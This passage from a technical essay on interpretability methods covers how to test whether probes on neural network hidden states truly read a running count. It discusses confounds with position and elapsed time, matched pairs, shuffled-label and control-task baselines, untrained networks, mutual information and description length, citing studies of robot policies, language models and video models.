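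Elapsed time can't explain this result, but the pace of the laps might. If two episodes have lasted equally long but one is on its fourth lap and the other on its second, the first has had shorter laps or fewer pauses. A state that recorded the length of recent laps would help a classifier tell them apart. Comparing episodes whose most recent laps took the same time but whose lap counts differ could rule this out.

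A count equals the elapsed time multiplied by the average rate, so it rises with the rate when the time is fixed and with time when the rate is fixed. Researchers who study number sense in people and animals have long had to deal with this problem. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* explains that tests presenting one item after another need controls for timing, because more items usually take longer to present. In *The role of non-numerical information in the perception of temporal numerosity*, Cicchini, Anobile and colleagues (2023) showed adults sequences of flashes at several durations and frequencies, so that the same number occurred in both short, fast sequences and long, slow ones.

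*RepProbe*, the study of video models that count repeated actions, controls for duration but not for repetition rate. Its synthetic clips all last four seconds, so a clip with 16 repetitions must repeat the action twice as fast as a clip with eight. *RepProbe* concludes that the decodable count reflects repetitions and not duration, but a probe could be reading the repetition rate instead.

The frame sampling also gives reason to doubt that these models tally every repetition. At the paper's usual settings, both probed models receive 16 frames from a four-second clip. For counts from 14 to 20, this is about one frame per repetition, too few to show where each cycle starts and finishes. The probes still came within one of the true count on 91% of these clips for one model and 94% for the other. They may have relied on the pattern that each speed leaves in the sampled frames. Clips of varied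 length and speed, with several frames per repetition, would test this.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two sequences with the same length but different counts. In the 60-symbol task, a researcher can copy a sequence, change three non-targets before step 30 into targets, and compare the readouts at step 30. A readout that tracks only position would be the same for both sequences, while a readout of the count should differ by three. The location of the changes should vary across pairs, because a memory of recent symbols could otherwise produce part of the difference. The researcher can also make pairs that have the same count but a different order of symbols, for which the readout should stay the same.

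A hypothetical network that stores each symbol but never adds them up would pass both tests. Matched pairs separate the count from position, but they can't show that the network computed the count by adding.

*Repetition, Not Length* (2026) tests text-to-speech systems on pairs of texts with the same number of words. One text repeats a word up to 32 times, and the other replaces the copies with different fillers, so a difference in word count can't explain the system's errors. These pairs would be too easy for a counting probe, because a network that only detects whether a word repeats would also distinguish them. The comparison should therefore include intermediate counts, such as 8 and 12 copies among 16 words.

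Intermediate counts are easy to generate. In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), language models judge which of two target letters is more common in a sequence. The generator separately sets the length, the share of distractors and the difference between the two targets' counts, then shuffles the letters. One setting produces a 39-letter sequence with 17 of the more common target, 14 of the other and 8 distractors.

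Even when words are matched on one quantity, another can still predict the count. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the count is the number of times a given letter occurs in a word. When the researchers matched words only on length, a predictor given only the length was right 27% of the time, but one given the number of letters that were repeats was right 59% of the time. In the final design, every word has exactly two repeats, and the counts 1, 2 and 3 are equally common at each length from six to nine. The repetition predictor's accuracy then fell to 27%, below the one-third expected from guessing. A predictor given which letters the word contains was still right 40% of the time.

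*Confounds in neuroimaging*, which discusses decoding from brain scans, points out that matching on a strong confound discards much of the data at the extremes. The decoder then has less data and a narrower range to learn from. A researcher who generates her own sequences can produce more matched pairs, but someone who works with recorded data, such as videos or robot demonstrations, usually can't.

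### Measuring what the confounds explain

If the design leaves a confound in place, the researcher can measure how well it predicts the count without the network. This takes a baseline probe whose only inputs are the suspected confounds, such as the step number, the number of targets in the last ten symbols, and the time since the last target. The baseline probe uses the same training and test seeds as the real probe. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* makes this kind of comparison between its count probes and a readout from other quantities that the task defines.

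The baseline should be at least as flexible as the real probe. Otherwise, the real probe may score higher only because it can fit a curve that the baseline can't. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tried nonlinear baselines for a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests. A logistic regression on prompt length alone scored 0.657, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and no nonlinear model of prompt length did better. The probe on hidden states scored 0.881.

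Shuffling labels within each position gives a position baseline without having to choose its inputs. In the 60-symbol task, the researcher would shuffle the counts across training sequences at each step, fit the probe to the shuffled counts, and score it on the real counts of the test seeds. Shuffling preserves the average count at each step, so with enough data the probe's score approaches the score it can get from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses a similar control, because states from early in a chain of thought tend to have different labels from later ones. The probes trained on real labels scored higher than the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on the same scale.

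Partial $R^2$ expresses the advantage over the baseline as a share of what the confounds leave unexplained. The researcher predicts the count from the confounds alone and then from the confounds together with the probe's output, and calculates

$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{confounds}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{confounds}}} .$$

Suppose the combined prediction has an $R^2$ of 0.93. If the target probability is 0.1, position alone explains 0.52 of the variance and the partial $R^2$ is 0.85, which would be good evidence of a count. If the target probability is 0.5, position alone explains 0.91 and the partial $R^2$ is only 0.24, which would be weak evidence.

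*RepProbe* makes this adjustment for its clips of real exercise, in which the number of repetitions and the duration have a correlation of 0.62. For Cosmos-Reason2, one of the two probed models, predicting the count from duration alone gave an average error of 57% of the true count, compared with 30% for the probe. After adjustment for duration, the probe's output still had a correlation of 0.71 with the count. Squaring this gives a partial $R^2$ of about 0.50, so the probe accounts for about half of the variance that duration doesn't. Partial $R^2$ can only correct for the confounds that a researcher includes, and this adjustment leaves out the speed of the movement.

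A researcher can also remove the confound from the hidden states before fitting the probe, by regressing each activation on the step number and keeping the residuals. She should fit this regression on the training data alone, as *Family lexicon* does when it removes the effect of name length from brain recordings. In the code-correctness study, removing prompt length in this way lowered the probe's score only slightly, from 0.881 to 0.842.

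For a running count, this procedure can lower the probe's score even when the network counts perfectly. The tally network has a unit equal to the count $c$. After the researcher removes position, the unit holds $c - 0.1t$, which explains only 48% of the pooled variance in the count. The researcher must also remove position from the labels to bring the score back to 1.

Removing $t$ linearly can also leave part of the confound in the activations. If a network stores $t$, $t^2$ and $t^3$ in separate units, the residuals of $t^2$ and $t^3$ still identify every step, so a kNN probe could recover the average count at each step. Scoring the probe within each step avoids this problem.

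### A robot memory that tracks time

Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, show how far elapsed time can substitute for a count. They studied policies, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. In one simulated task, the robot must pick up a cube and put it down between one and five times. In another, it carries the cube back and forth up to three times. It must then press a button. The main policy's memory holds 32 frames, spaced evenly over the episode so far, each with a time stamp.

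The policy learned from demonstrations that proceed at a steady pace, so elapsed time tends to rise with the count. Guessing the most common number of completed repetitions at each time step was right 89% of the time for picking and 80% for swinging, compared with 47% and 42% when always guessing the most common number overall. The same confound exists outside simulation. In recordings of people operating real robots, time alone predicted the number of repetitions correctly 92% to 93% of the time when each demonstration had three cycles, and 62% in a more varied collection.

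Zhang and An separated time from progress by making the robot hold still twice for five seconds while nothing in the scene changed. Successes fell from 47 to 16 of 50 episodes for picking and from 44 to 10 for swinging. In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early. When the frames from the pause were kept out of its memory, it succeeded in 45 picking episodes and 47 swinging episodes, so the interruption itself did no harm.

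Changing the time stamps alone had a similar effect. With the stamps multiplied by 1.5 and no pause, successes at picking fell to 18 episodes, and every failure was an early press. With the stamps halved, most failures came from extra repetitions. A pause also hurt a policy trained without time stamps, because the frames from the pause take up places in the memory. Its successes fell from 42 to 21 for picking and from 47 to 14 for swinging.

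The researchers then probed the memories of two policies they had trained themselves, one with time stamps and one without. They fitted ridge regressions on 100 demonstrations per task to predict elapsed steps and completed repetitions, and held out whole episodes for testing. Afterwards they inserted two 100-step pauses into the remembered frames, which left the true number of repetitions unchanged, and applied the probes again.

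| Policy and task | $R^2$, elapsed steps | $R^2$, repetitions | Shift in elapsed steps | Shift in repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stamps, picking | 0.999 | 0.958 | 199 | +1.38 |
| With stamps, swinging | 0.999 | 0.955 | 197 | +1.31 |
| Without stamps, picking | 0.919 | 0.927 | 113 | +0.94 |
| Without stamps, swinging | 0.891 | 0.920 | 55 | +0.53 |

All four repetition probes scored above 0.9 on new episodes, but all four readings also rose when the robot had done nothing. For picking with time stamps, one repetition takes about 139 steps, so 200 steps would normally contain 1.44 repetitions. The reading rose by 1.38 over 200 idle steps, which means the probe was responding almost entirely to time.

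Zhang and An draw no conclusion from the inserted pauses for the policy without stamps. Before the first run, they had decided to conclude that pauses inflate the repetition reading only if that reading rose by more than 0.3 and the elapsed-time reading rose by at least half of the 200 inserted steps. Both conditions held for picking, but for swinging the repetition reading rose by 0.53 while the elapsed-time reading rose by only 27% of the inserted steps. They also caution that a probe for repetitions partly reads elapsed time, since the two rise together in the demonstrations, and that a linear readout shows what the memory holds but not how the policy uses it.

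The shifts don't show that the memory lacks a separate count either. The probes were trained on demonstrations with almost no idle time, so a direction that tracks elapsed time would fit about as well as one that tracks repetitions. Refitting the probes on episodes with pauses of random length would test whether the count can be read from the memory regardless of the pauses.

### Counting failed logins

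An order-blind ceiling is a stricter form of confound baseline. An informal 2026 experiment calculated one for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that processed about 4,000 invented login-session records. In these records, three failed attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the failure count to zero. A session is always in one of six states: no failures, one failure, two failures, locked, logged in, or rule broken. These states form a finite automaton, meaning that each event moves the session from one state to another by a fixed rule. The text never names the current state, and the third failure produces the same error message as the first two.

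A logistic regression probe on the activations identified the state 88.6% of the time in held-out sessions. A classifier given only the words of the record was right 76.9% of the time. The experimenters then selected cases in which the same events could lead to different states, depending on their order. On these cases, no method based only on which events occurred, and how often, could exceed 60.4%. The probe reached 80.8%, so the activations reflect the order of events.

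That result doesn't show counting, because a method that ignores order can also get the number of failed logins. Telling two failures from a locked account does require a running count. When the experimenters limited the choice to those two states in the order-dependent cases, the probe was right 50.8% of the time, close to chance. No layer was meaningfully better, and accuracy was still only 56% in a second set of records that stated the lockout rule at the start.

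The probe's errors depended on how much uneventful text followed the last failed attempt. It correctly identified "two failures" 82% of the time immediately after the attempt, but only 34% after two to four filler turns and 10% after five to eight. For "locked", accuracy rose from 59% to as much as 96% as the filler grew. The experimenters interpret this as the model becoming more certain of a lockout, but the probe may instead be using the amount of filler as a cue. A locked session can never leave that state, so long uneventful stretches may be more common after a lockout. Refitting the probe with the same distribution of filler lengths for both states would test this.

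They also trained two new probes on separate halves of the data and compared them on the cases that the original probe got wrong. The two agreed on only 34% of these cases, and the researchers concluded that the model had kept no count, rather than a wrong one. The disagreement makes a stable wrong count less likely. But every probe was a logistic regression, so the two states could still be separated in the activations by a curved boundary, which a linear probe would miss.

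## Baselines for the probe and for the network

Even after a researcher has controlled for position and elapsed time, a probe can score well when the network keeps no count. The probe may have memorised its labels, or it may predict the count from the current symbol alone. It may also do the counting itself, since even a network with random weights may preserve enough of its input for that. To test these explanations, the researcher changes the labels, the layer or the network's weights, and fits the probe again.

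### Shuffled labels

The simplest control keeps the hidden states and reassigns the counts to them at random. If the probe scores as well on the shuffled counts as on the real ones, its score doesn't depend on any relation between a state and its own count. How much this control rules out depends on how the experimenter shuffles the counts.

Shuffling single labels across all 6,000 states of the 60-symbol task gives a baseline that is too easy to beat. Real counts never decrease within a sequence, but shuffled counts rise and fall from step to step, so the probe can't use the step number to predict them. Its best strategy is to always predict the most common count, 1, which is correct for about 16% of the states. Even the position network, which stores only the step number, beats this baseline.

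Exchanging whole label sequences between seeds is a stricter test. The researcher gives seed 47 all 60 counts from seed 12, gives seed 3 those from seed 47, and so on. Each sequence then has a realistic, steadily rising run of counts from another sequence. With a seed split, a probe can still learn how the count rises with position, so its $R^2$ can reach the 0.52 that position alone yields. To beat this baseline, a probe has to use information about the particular symbols in each sequence, although that information could be a memory of recent symbols instead of a count.

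The exchange also exposes leakage. The imagined fingerprint network holds only a random pattern for each sequence and a trace of the step number. These are the exact-match scores of a kNN probe with $k = 1$ on its states, when the researcher fits and scores the probe on the same version of the labels:

| Labels | Random split of states | Split by seed |
|---|---|---|
| True counts | 0.90 | 0.23 |
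| Single labels shuffled across all states | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Labels shuffled between seeds at each step | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Whole label sequences exchanged between seeds | 0.90 | 0.23 |

With a random split, the probe scores 0.90 on the true labels, but it also scores 0.90 when each sequence is given the labels of another, because neighbouring states still have similar labels. The probe can therefore reach 0.90 without a count. A researcher who only shuffled single labels would compare 0.90 with 0.13 and wrongly conclude that the network counts.

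Labels can be exchanged only between episodes of equal length. If episodes end when the agent completes its task, longer ones will tend to have higher counts, so the researcher should exchange labels among episodes of similar length and trim them to match. She should also repeat the exchange at random, for example 99 times. If position were the only link between states and counts, the score with the true labels would beat all 99 scores with exchanged labels just 1% of the time.

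A probe with shuffled labels can score high by luck, especially if a study tries many layers and positions. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* reports the highest $R^2$ that any such probe reached in one of its experiments, 0.128. The real probes predicted the number of *a*'s minus the number of inverses. One linear probe per model, fitted to nine positions at once, had an $R^2$ of at least 0.993 at every position from 16 to 100. Position can't explain this result, because *a* and its inverse are equally common, so the average difference is zero at every step.

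In a later experiment, the probes were used to predict the combined count of *a*'s and inverses. The paper had set a limit of 0.02 for the $R^2$ of probes with shuffled labels, but one of these probes reached 0.079. The paper therefore treats its weak readouts of counts over short stretches as unconfirmed.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Random labels are hard to learn if every state has its own, so a control task gives the same random label to all the states that share some feature. A probe can then succeed by memorising the label for each value of that feature. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used the word as the feature. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for each word's part of speech, using a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred.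 They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so that guessing common tags would work about equally well on both tasks.

All figures below are percentages, except for selectivity (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task), which is in percentage points:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
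| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so the MLP's tiny advantage may come from memorising words. Reducing the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its score on the real task by only 0.1 points and made it much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, was the usual way to restrain a probe, but it didn't help. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the large MLP's selectivity was 4.1. On another task, predicting which word each word depends on, the large MLP did slightly better on arbitrary answers (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

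A control task can also overturn an apparent success. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, directions that make a language model perform a task when added to its hidden state. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked even though applying the model's own output stage to earlier layers could not recover the correct answer. An MLP probe recovered it in five of those ten.

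The probes also seemed to name an object's colour successfully, with the right answer among their top ten guesses more than 82% of the time. Nadaf rejected six of these results because the control task indicated that the probes were relying on how common each colour was. A lenient score for counts would have the same weakness. In the 60-symbol task, always guessing the ten counts from 0 to 9 would include the right count for about 99% of the states.

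### Adapting control tasks to counts

The obvious control task, renaming the counts, doesn't work for every probe. Suppose the researcher relabels every 0 as 7, every 1 as 3, and so on. Multinomial logistic regression can attach the old weights for each count to its new name and score exactly as before, so its selectivity would be zero even on the tally network, which does count. Renaming doesn't change the score of a kNN probe that takes a vote, either.

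Randomly renaming the counts is an informative test for a scalar regression. If a single unit stores the counts from 0 to 12 and all are equally common, the best linear fit has an $R^2$ of 1 for the true counts, but an average of only $1/12$, or about 0.08, for a random renaming. If the regression does nearly as well on the renamed counts, the states probably keep each count in its own direction. The regression can then fit any assignment of numbers to the counts, so its success on the true counts doesn't show that the network places them in order along a line.

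Giving each sequence an arbitrary label also fails, because with a seed split the probe never sees the test sequences' labels during training. Every probe therefore scores at chance. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for words that occurred in its training data. A control task for counts needs labels based on a feature that recurs across seeds.

A natural control task assigns labels by step number. The researcher draws a random count for each of the 60 steps, in proportion to how common each count is, and labels every state at that step with it. A probe that does well on this task can learn an arbitrary label for each step, so on the real task it could be predicting the typical count for each step.

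The last five symbols are a worse choice when targets are rare. With a target probability of 0.1, about 59% of full five-symbol stretches contain no target, so a probe can reach about 59% accuracy on them by always predicting the same label.

High selectivity still doesn't show that the network counts, because control tasks measure how well a probe memorises, and a probe can compute a sum without memorising. For example, the recording network only stores the symbols, but a linear probe gets the exact count by adding them up. The same probe would do poorly on arbitrary labels for the steps, because the stored symbols don't clearly identify the current step. It would therefore be very selective even though the probe does all the adding.

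Selectivity depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) repeated the part-of-speech control task on the language model GPT-2, first with its trained weights and then with random ones. With random weights, an MLP probe's control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and a logistic regression's from 48.8% to 35.8%. The accuracy of a third method, which trains a prefix that prompts the model itself to give the label, fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. These drops show that control accuracy doesn't depend only on the probe's ability to memorise arbitrary labels. To memorise a label for each word, a probe has to identify the word from its hidden state, and this was harder with random weights.

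The tally network's state contains no step number, so even a very flexible probe would do badly on arbitrary labels for the steps. A researcher can use selectivity to compare probes on the same states, but differences in selectivity between layers or networks are ambiguous. Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher at ELMo's first layer than at its second (97.2% against 96.6%), while selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the word may simply be easier to identify from the first layer.

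### What the input provides

An embedding baseline fits the same probe to the vectors that enter the network, before any layer has combined information from different positions. It tests whether the current symbol alone predicts the count. In some transformers, including GPT-2, the input vector also contains a learned code for position, so the baseline tests whether symbol and position together predict the count. If a model adds position only inside the attention modules, the researcher needs a separate position baseline.

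*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* compares its count probes with several baselines of this kind. Its task uses four equally common symbols, *a*, *b* and their inverses. The network has to output the difference between the numbers of *a*'s and inverse *a*'s, the same difference for *b*, and a third number that depends on the order of the symbols. It doesn't have to output the number of *a*'s itself. The probes read the first layer's output at a single position and predict counts over the symbols before it, and their scores come from strings in which the current symbol is *b*. These probes were nearly always right after rounding (99.22% to 100%), whereas the baselines for the number of *a*'s at position 64 scored:

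| Baseline | $R^2$ | Exact match after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the current symbol | −0.0005 | 9.6% |
| First-layer state, shuffled training counts | −0.014 | 10.2% |
| The two differences and the current symbol | 0.669 | 19.6% |

The first two baselines do no better than a constant guess. The embedding baseline can't do better because every test string has the same current symbol and therefore the same embedding.

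The third baseline addresses a more serious possibility. The network needs the two differences for its task, so the probe might be estimating the number of *a*'s from them. If $A$ is the number of *a*'s among $n$ random symbols and $X$ is the difference between *a*'s and inverse *a*'s, the share of the variance in $A$ that $X$ explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,X)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(A)\,\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{(n/4)^2}{(3n/16)(n/2)} = \frac{2}{3} .$$

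The difference for *b* adds nothing, because it is uncorrelated with $A$. The measured 0.669 is almost exactly this value. A linear probe can therefore recover much more about the number of *a*'s from the hidden state than from the two differences. As the paper notes, this comparison doesn't rule out a nonlinear code for the differences or show that the network's output depends on the individual counts.

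### Networks with random weights

An untrained network of the same architecture shows how much of a probe's score comes from the design alone. For running counts, this can be a lot. Take a recurrent network without nonlinear units, with random weights $A$ and $b$, that computes

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + x_t b , \qquad \text{so that} \qquad h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} x_i A^{t-i} b .$$

Each target adds the vector $b$ to the state $h_t$, and every later step multiplies that vector by $A$. If the state has 256 dimensions, the 60 vectors $b, Ab, \dots, A^{59}b$ are almost certainly linearly independent. Some weight vector $w$ therefore satisfies $w \cdot A^{j} b = 1$ for every $j$ from 0 to 59, so $w \cdot h_t$ equals the exact count at every step.

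This network is a scrambled version of the recording network. In practice, the probe may not find these weights. If $A$ rotates the state and shrinks it by 10% at each step, a target from 59 steps ago has shrunk to about 0.2% of its original size. The probe would have to amplify it 500-fold, which a ridge penalty discourages. Training could therefore make the count much easier to read without adding any information.

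Untrained transformers can reveal the count in a different way. With small random weights, an attention head gives roughly equal weight to all the positions it can see. If $v_1$ is the vector it copies from a target and $v_0$ the vector from a non-target, its output is approximately

$$\frac{c_t v_1 + (t - c_t) v_0}{t} = v_0 + \frac{c_t}{t}(v_1 - v_0) .$$

The output of untrained attention varies linearly with the share of targets so far. At a fixed step $t$, the count is $t$ times this share, so a linear probe can read the count from the output. Scoring the probe at a single step therefore gives untrained attention an advantage, although it is a good control for position.

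Averaging over earlier positions may explain the near-perfect readout of individual counts in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, because it would provide those counts whether the network needed them or not. The probes read the first layer of a transformer at one position at a time, and none of the three baselines was an untrained copy of the network. Linear probes could also read both the total difference and the average difference per symbol from the second layer, and the paper says that this doesn't identify which of them the network uses.

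In *Pre-trained Models Can Count (Almost)*, Aota, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) tested untrained networks on counting objects in still images, which involves a total instead of a running count. One task used images of red and blue discs of the same size. The researchers averaged the features of ResNet-50, a network trained to classify photographs, over each image and trained an MLP with 128 hidden units to predict the number of discs from these averages. At the second of ResNet-50's four stages, the mean absolute error was 1.1 for red discs, 1.0 for blue discs and 0.9 for the total. When ResNet-50 had random weights, the errors were 10.9, 9.3 and 11.8. Its architecture alone therefore doesn't explain why the MLP could predict the count from the trained features.

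The same task gave the opposite result for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with attention. With random weights, they counted red discs with an error of about 1, slightly better than the trained ResNet-50. Training made three of the four models worse at this task. The untrained models probably did well because averaging the patches preserves the total area of each colour, which is enough to count discs of one size. A researcher who used ResNet-50's baseline for a vision transformer would have credited training with an ability that the untrained model already had.

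This shortcut works less well when the task requires recognition. On images that mixed squares and hexagons, the untrained vision transformers counted all the shapes with errors below 0.5. When they had to count only the squares, their errors rose to about 5, while the trained models reached errors below 1 at their best layers. Adding distractors that look similar to the targets would also make the comparison between trained and untrained networks more informative for running counts.

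A comparison between trained and untrained networks still needs a control for position. An informal 2026 experiment trained small transformers on web-server logs and used an MLP probe to predict how many large responses a session had included so far. The probe scored 0.29 higher on trained networks than on untrained ones. Part of this gap arose because the trained networks represented position more sharply, and controlling for position reduced the gap to 0.22. The experimenter had predicted a gap of at most 0.10, because the networks didn't need the count to predict the next entry in the log.

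A fair comparison uses several untrained networks, each from its own training seed, with the same sequences and the same seed split. The researcher should also choose the layer and the penalty separately for the untrained networks. Their activations may have a different scale, so a penalty that suits the trained network could make them look worse than they are.

### The dispute over flexible probes

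Researchers disagree about whether a probe's flexibility is a flaw. Hewitt and Liang argue that if a state preserves its whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A high score may then reflect what the probe has learned rather than how the network organises information. They therefore favour probes that do well on the real task and badly on the control task.

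Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from a different definition of probing: estimating the mutual information between a hidden state and a property. For a count $c$ and a state $h$, this is

$$I(c;h) = H(c) - H(c \mid h) \;\geq\; H(c) - H_q(c \mid h) ,$$

where $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about the count before seeing the state and $H(c \mid h)$ is what remains afterwards. $H_q(c \mid h)$ is the probe's average loss on new data, measured in bits. No probe can have an average loss below the true remaining uncertainty, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information in the state. The most accurate bound comes from the probe with the lowest loss, however complex it is, and restricting the probe can only make the estimate worse.

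On this view, it doesn't matter if a probe memorises which words are nouns, because the state identifies the word and the word carries information about its part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues call it a "false dichotomy" to ask whether the state encodes a property or the probe has learned the task.

They also prove that a hidden state can't contain more information about a property than the network's input does. If every input produces a different state, the state contains exactly as much as the input. Mutual information is therefore a poor way to tell whether a network keeps a running count. In the 60-symbol task, the uncertainty about the count is about 3.1 bits when the researcher pools all the steps, and the symbols so far remove all of it. So do the states of the recording network, the untrained recurrent network above, and the tally network, which is the only one that counts. The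 position network's state provides about 0.6 bits, so it is the only one of the four that this measure would single out.

Pimentel and colleagues measure what a network adds by subtracting the information in a reduced version of the state, which they call a control function, from the information in the full state. They reduced each state of the language model BERT to the identity of its word. They estimated that the full state held more information about part of speech than the word alone in only five of eleven languages. It held more information about the grammatical relation between two words in every language, but never by more than 12%. A control function for counts could keep only the step number and the current symbol. Subtracting it would remove the information about position, but the remainder would still be the same for the tally and recording networks.

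A researcher who argues that a state lacks the count should try the best probe she can find. In *Pre-trained Models Can Count (Almost)*, an MLP probe with 128 hidden units on the first block of DINOv2, a trained vision transformer, miscounted the red discs by an average of 9.1. With 1,024 hidden units, the average error fell to 0.7, so the smaller probe had failed to extract a count that was there.

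To argue that a network has already computed the count, a researcher needs to know how easily a probe can extract it, which mutual information doesn't measure. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction. Selectivity is only a partial substitute because it doesn't penalise a probe for adding up stored symbols.

### Description length

Voita and Titov proposed a measure of this effort in 2020. They imagine a sender transmitting the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs. The message must also account for learning the probe, so a probe that needs many examples gets a longer message even if its final accuracy is perfect.

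One version of the measure divides the training data into blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, trains a probe on it, uses the probe's probabilities to encode the second block, retrains on both blocks, and continues in this way. With $K$ possible counts and $n_1$ states in the first block, the total length in bits is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} \; \sum_{i \in B_{j+1}} \log_2 p_j(c_i \mid h_i) ,$$

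where $B_{j+1}$ is the next of the $m$ blocks and $p_j$ is the probe trained on the first $j$ blocks. Another version instead charges directly for the information in the probe's weights. For running counts, each block should contain whole sequences, for the same reason as in a seed split.

Suppose there are 80 training seeds and 13 possible counts. Without a probe, encoding each label takes $\log_2 13 \approx 3.7$ bits, or about 17,800 bits for all 4,800 states. A probe that learned nothing from the first ten seeds and then predicted every count with certainty would reduce the total to about 2,200 bits. A probe that learned nothing from the first 60 seeds would reduce it only to about 13,300, even if it then predicted every count with certainty. Both probes would score 100% on the test seeds, but the second would need six times as many bits.

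This measure can separate the tally network from the recording network, which selectivity and mutual information can't do. On the tally network, a linear regression probe needs only two different counts to learn the rule, and one sequence will usually supply them. On the recording network, the probe has to learn a separate weight for each of the 60 units, and it learns nothing about a unit until a target appears at that position. About 35% of the units have never been active after ten seeds, and 1.5% after 40. The probe will keep making mistakes until nearly all the units have been active, and these mistakes lengthen the message.

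Description length depends on the probe family and on how noisy the states are, so only comparisons on the same sequences are meaningful. If a trained network spreads its count over hundreds of noisy activations, even a good probe may need many seeds to find the right weights. The message could then be as long as the one for the recording network, even though the trained network does count.

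## When a probe reads the count better than the network reports it

In many papers from 2026, researchers ask a network how many items there are, fit a probe to its hidden states, and find that the probe is right far more often than the network's own answer. Dai and Fan found this gap in language models, and El-Shangiti and colleagues found it in vision-language models. Most of the researchers conclude that the network has the count but fails to report it, but a faulty output stage is only one of several possible causes.

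### The argument

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A probe predicts the true count from a hidden state on new inputs.
2. The network often gives the wrong count for those inputs.
3. The probe is too simple to work out the count itself, so the state must already contain it.
4. The network produces its answer from that same state.
5. Therefore the network counted correctly, and the fault lies in the stage that turns the state into an answer.

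If the network never forms the count, a developer who wants to fix it has to teach it to count, but if only the output stage is faulty, a small repair might be enough.

The accuracies of the probe and the network are measurements, but comparing them is fair only if both are tested on the same question. The claims that the state already contained the count and that the network's answer came from that state are assumptions. The first assumption would fail for the imagined recording network, which stores every symbol separately, because a linear probe can add up the symbols itself.

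### Four studies of the gap

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked twelve language models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained a linear classifier for each letter at each layer and tested it on words not used in training. These probes recovered the count from the state at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers.

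Counting whole items gives a similar result. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven chat models bracketed lists of 3 to 15 items. On 520 lists of common words, the models' accuracy ranged from 30% to 89%. When a ridge regression predicted the count from the last-layer state at the answer position, its rounded prediction was correct for 92% to 98% of the lists.

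In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) used passages that mention one kind of thing to count, such as cats, among similar distractors. For counts from 1 to 9, a ridge probe on an early layer of Qwen3-8B, with its output rounded to the nearest integer, gave the correct count 98.7% of the time. The model itself ranked the correct digit above the other eight only 13.7% of the time, close to the 11.1% expected from guessing.

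*RepProbe* compares a probe's count with the model's own answer on video. The probe classifies the last-layer state at the end of the prompt into one of 20 counts, and the model's answer comes from the same forward pass. The table gives the mean absolute error on about 10,000 real clips, with counts from 1 to 20 equally common. The last row is the error from answering "ten" every time.

| Readout | All counts | 1–6 | 7–13 | 14–20 |
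|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, answer | 3.91 | 1.91 | 3.20 | 6.35 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, probe | 2.49 | 1.62 | 2.99 | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-VL, answer | 7.88 | 2.45 | 6.97 | 13.43 |
| Qwen3-VL, probe | 3.05 | 2.27 | 3.23 | 3.54 |
| Always "ten" | 5.00 | 6.50 | 1.71 | 7.00 |

### Unequal questions

Qwen3-VL's answers are less accurate than a constant guess of "ten". The model's error is 4.83 counts larger than the probe's, and always answering "ten" would close 2.88 counts of that gap. About 60% of the gap can therefore be closed using only the fact that counts run from 1 to 20, with no information about the clip. The probe learned this range from its labels, but the model's prompt specified only that the answer should be an integer.

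The shuffled-label control in *RepProbe* doesn't reveal this advantage. Its error was 6.57, about the same as random guessing, and a constant guess also has a lower error than that.

The probes' advantage is also mostly in estimating the count roughly. They gave the exact count for about 25% of clips with Cosmos-Reason2 and 22% with Qwen3-VL, while the models' answers were exact for 13% and 9%. For counts from 7 to 13, Cosmos-Reason2's answer was within one of the true count as often as its probe's estimate was. These figures support the claim that the final state carries more information about high counts than the answer does, but not that it holds the exact count.

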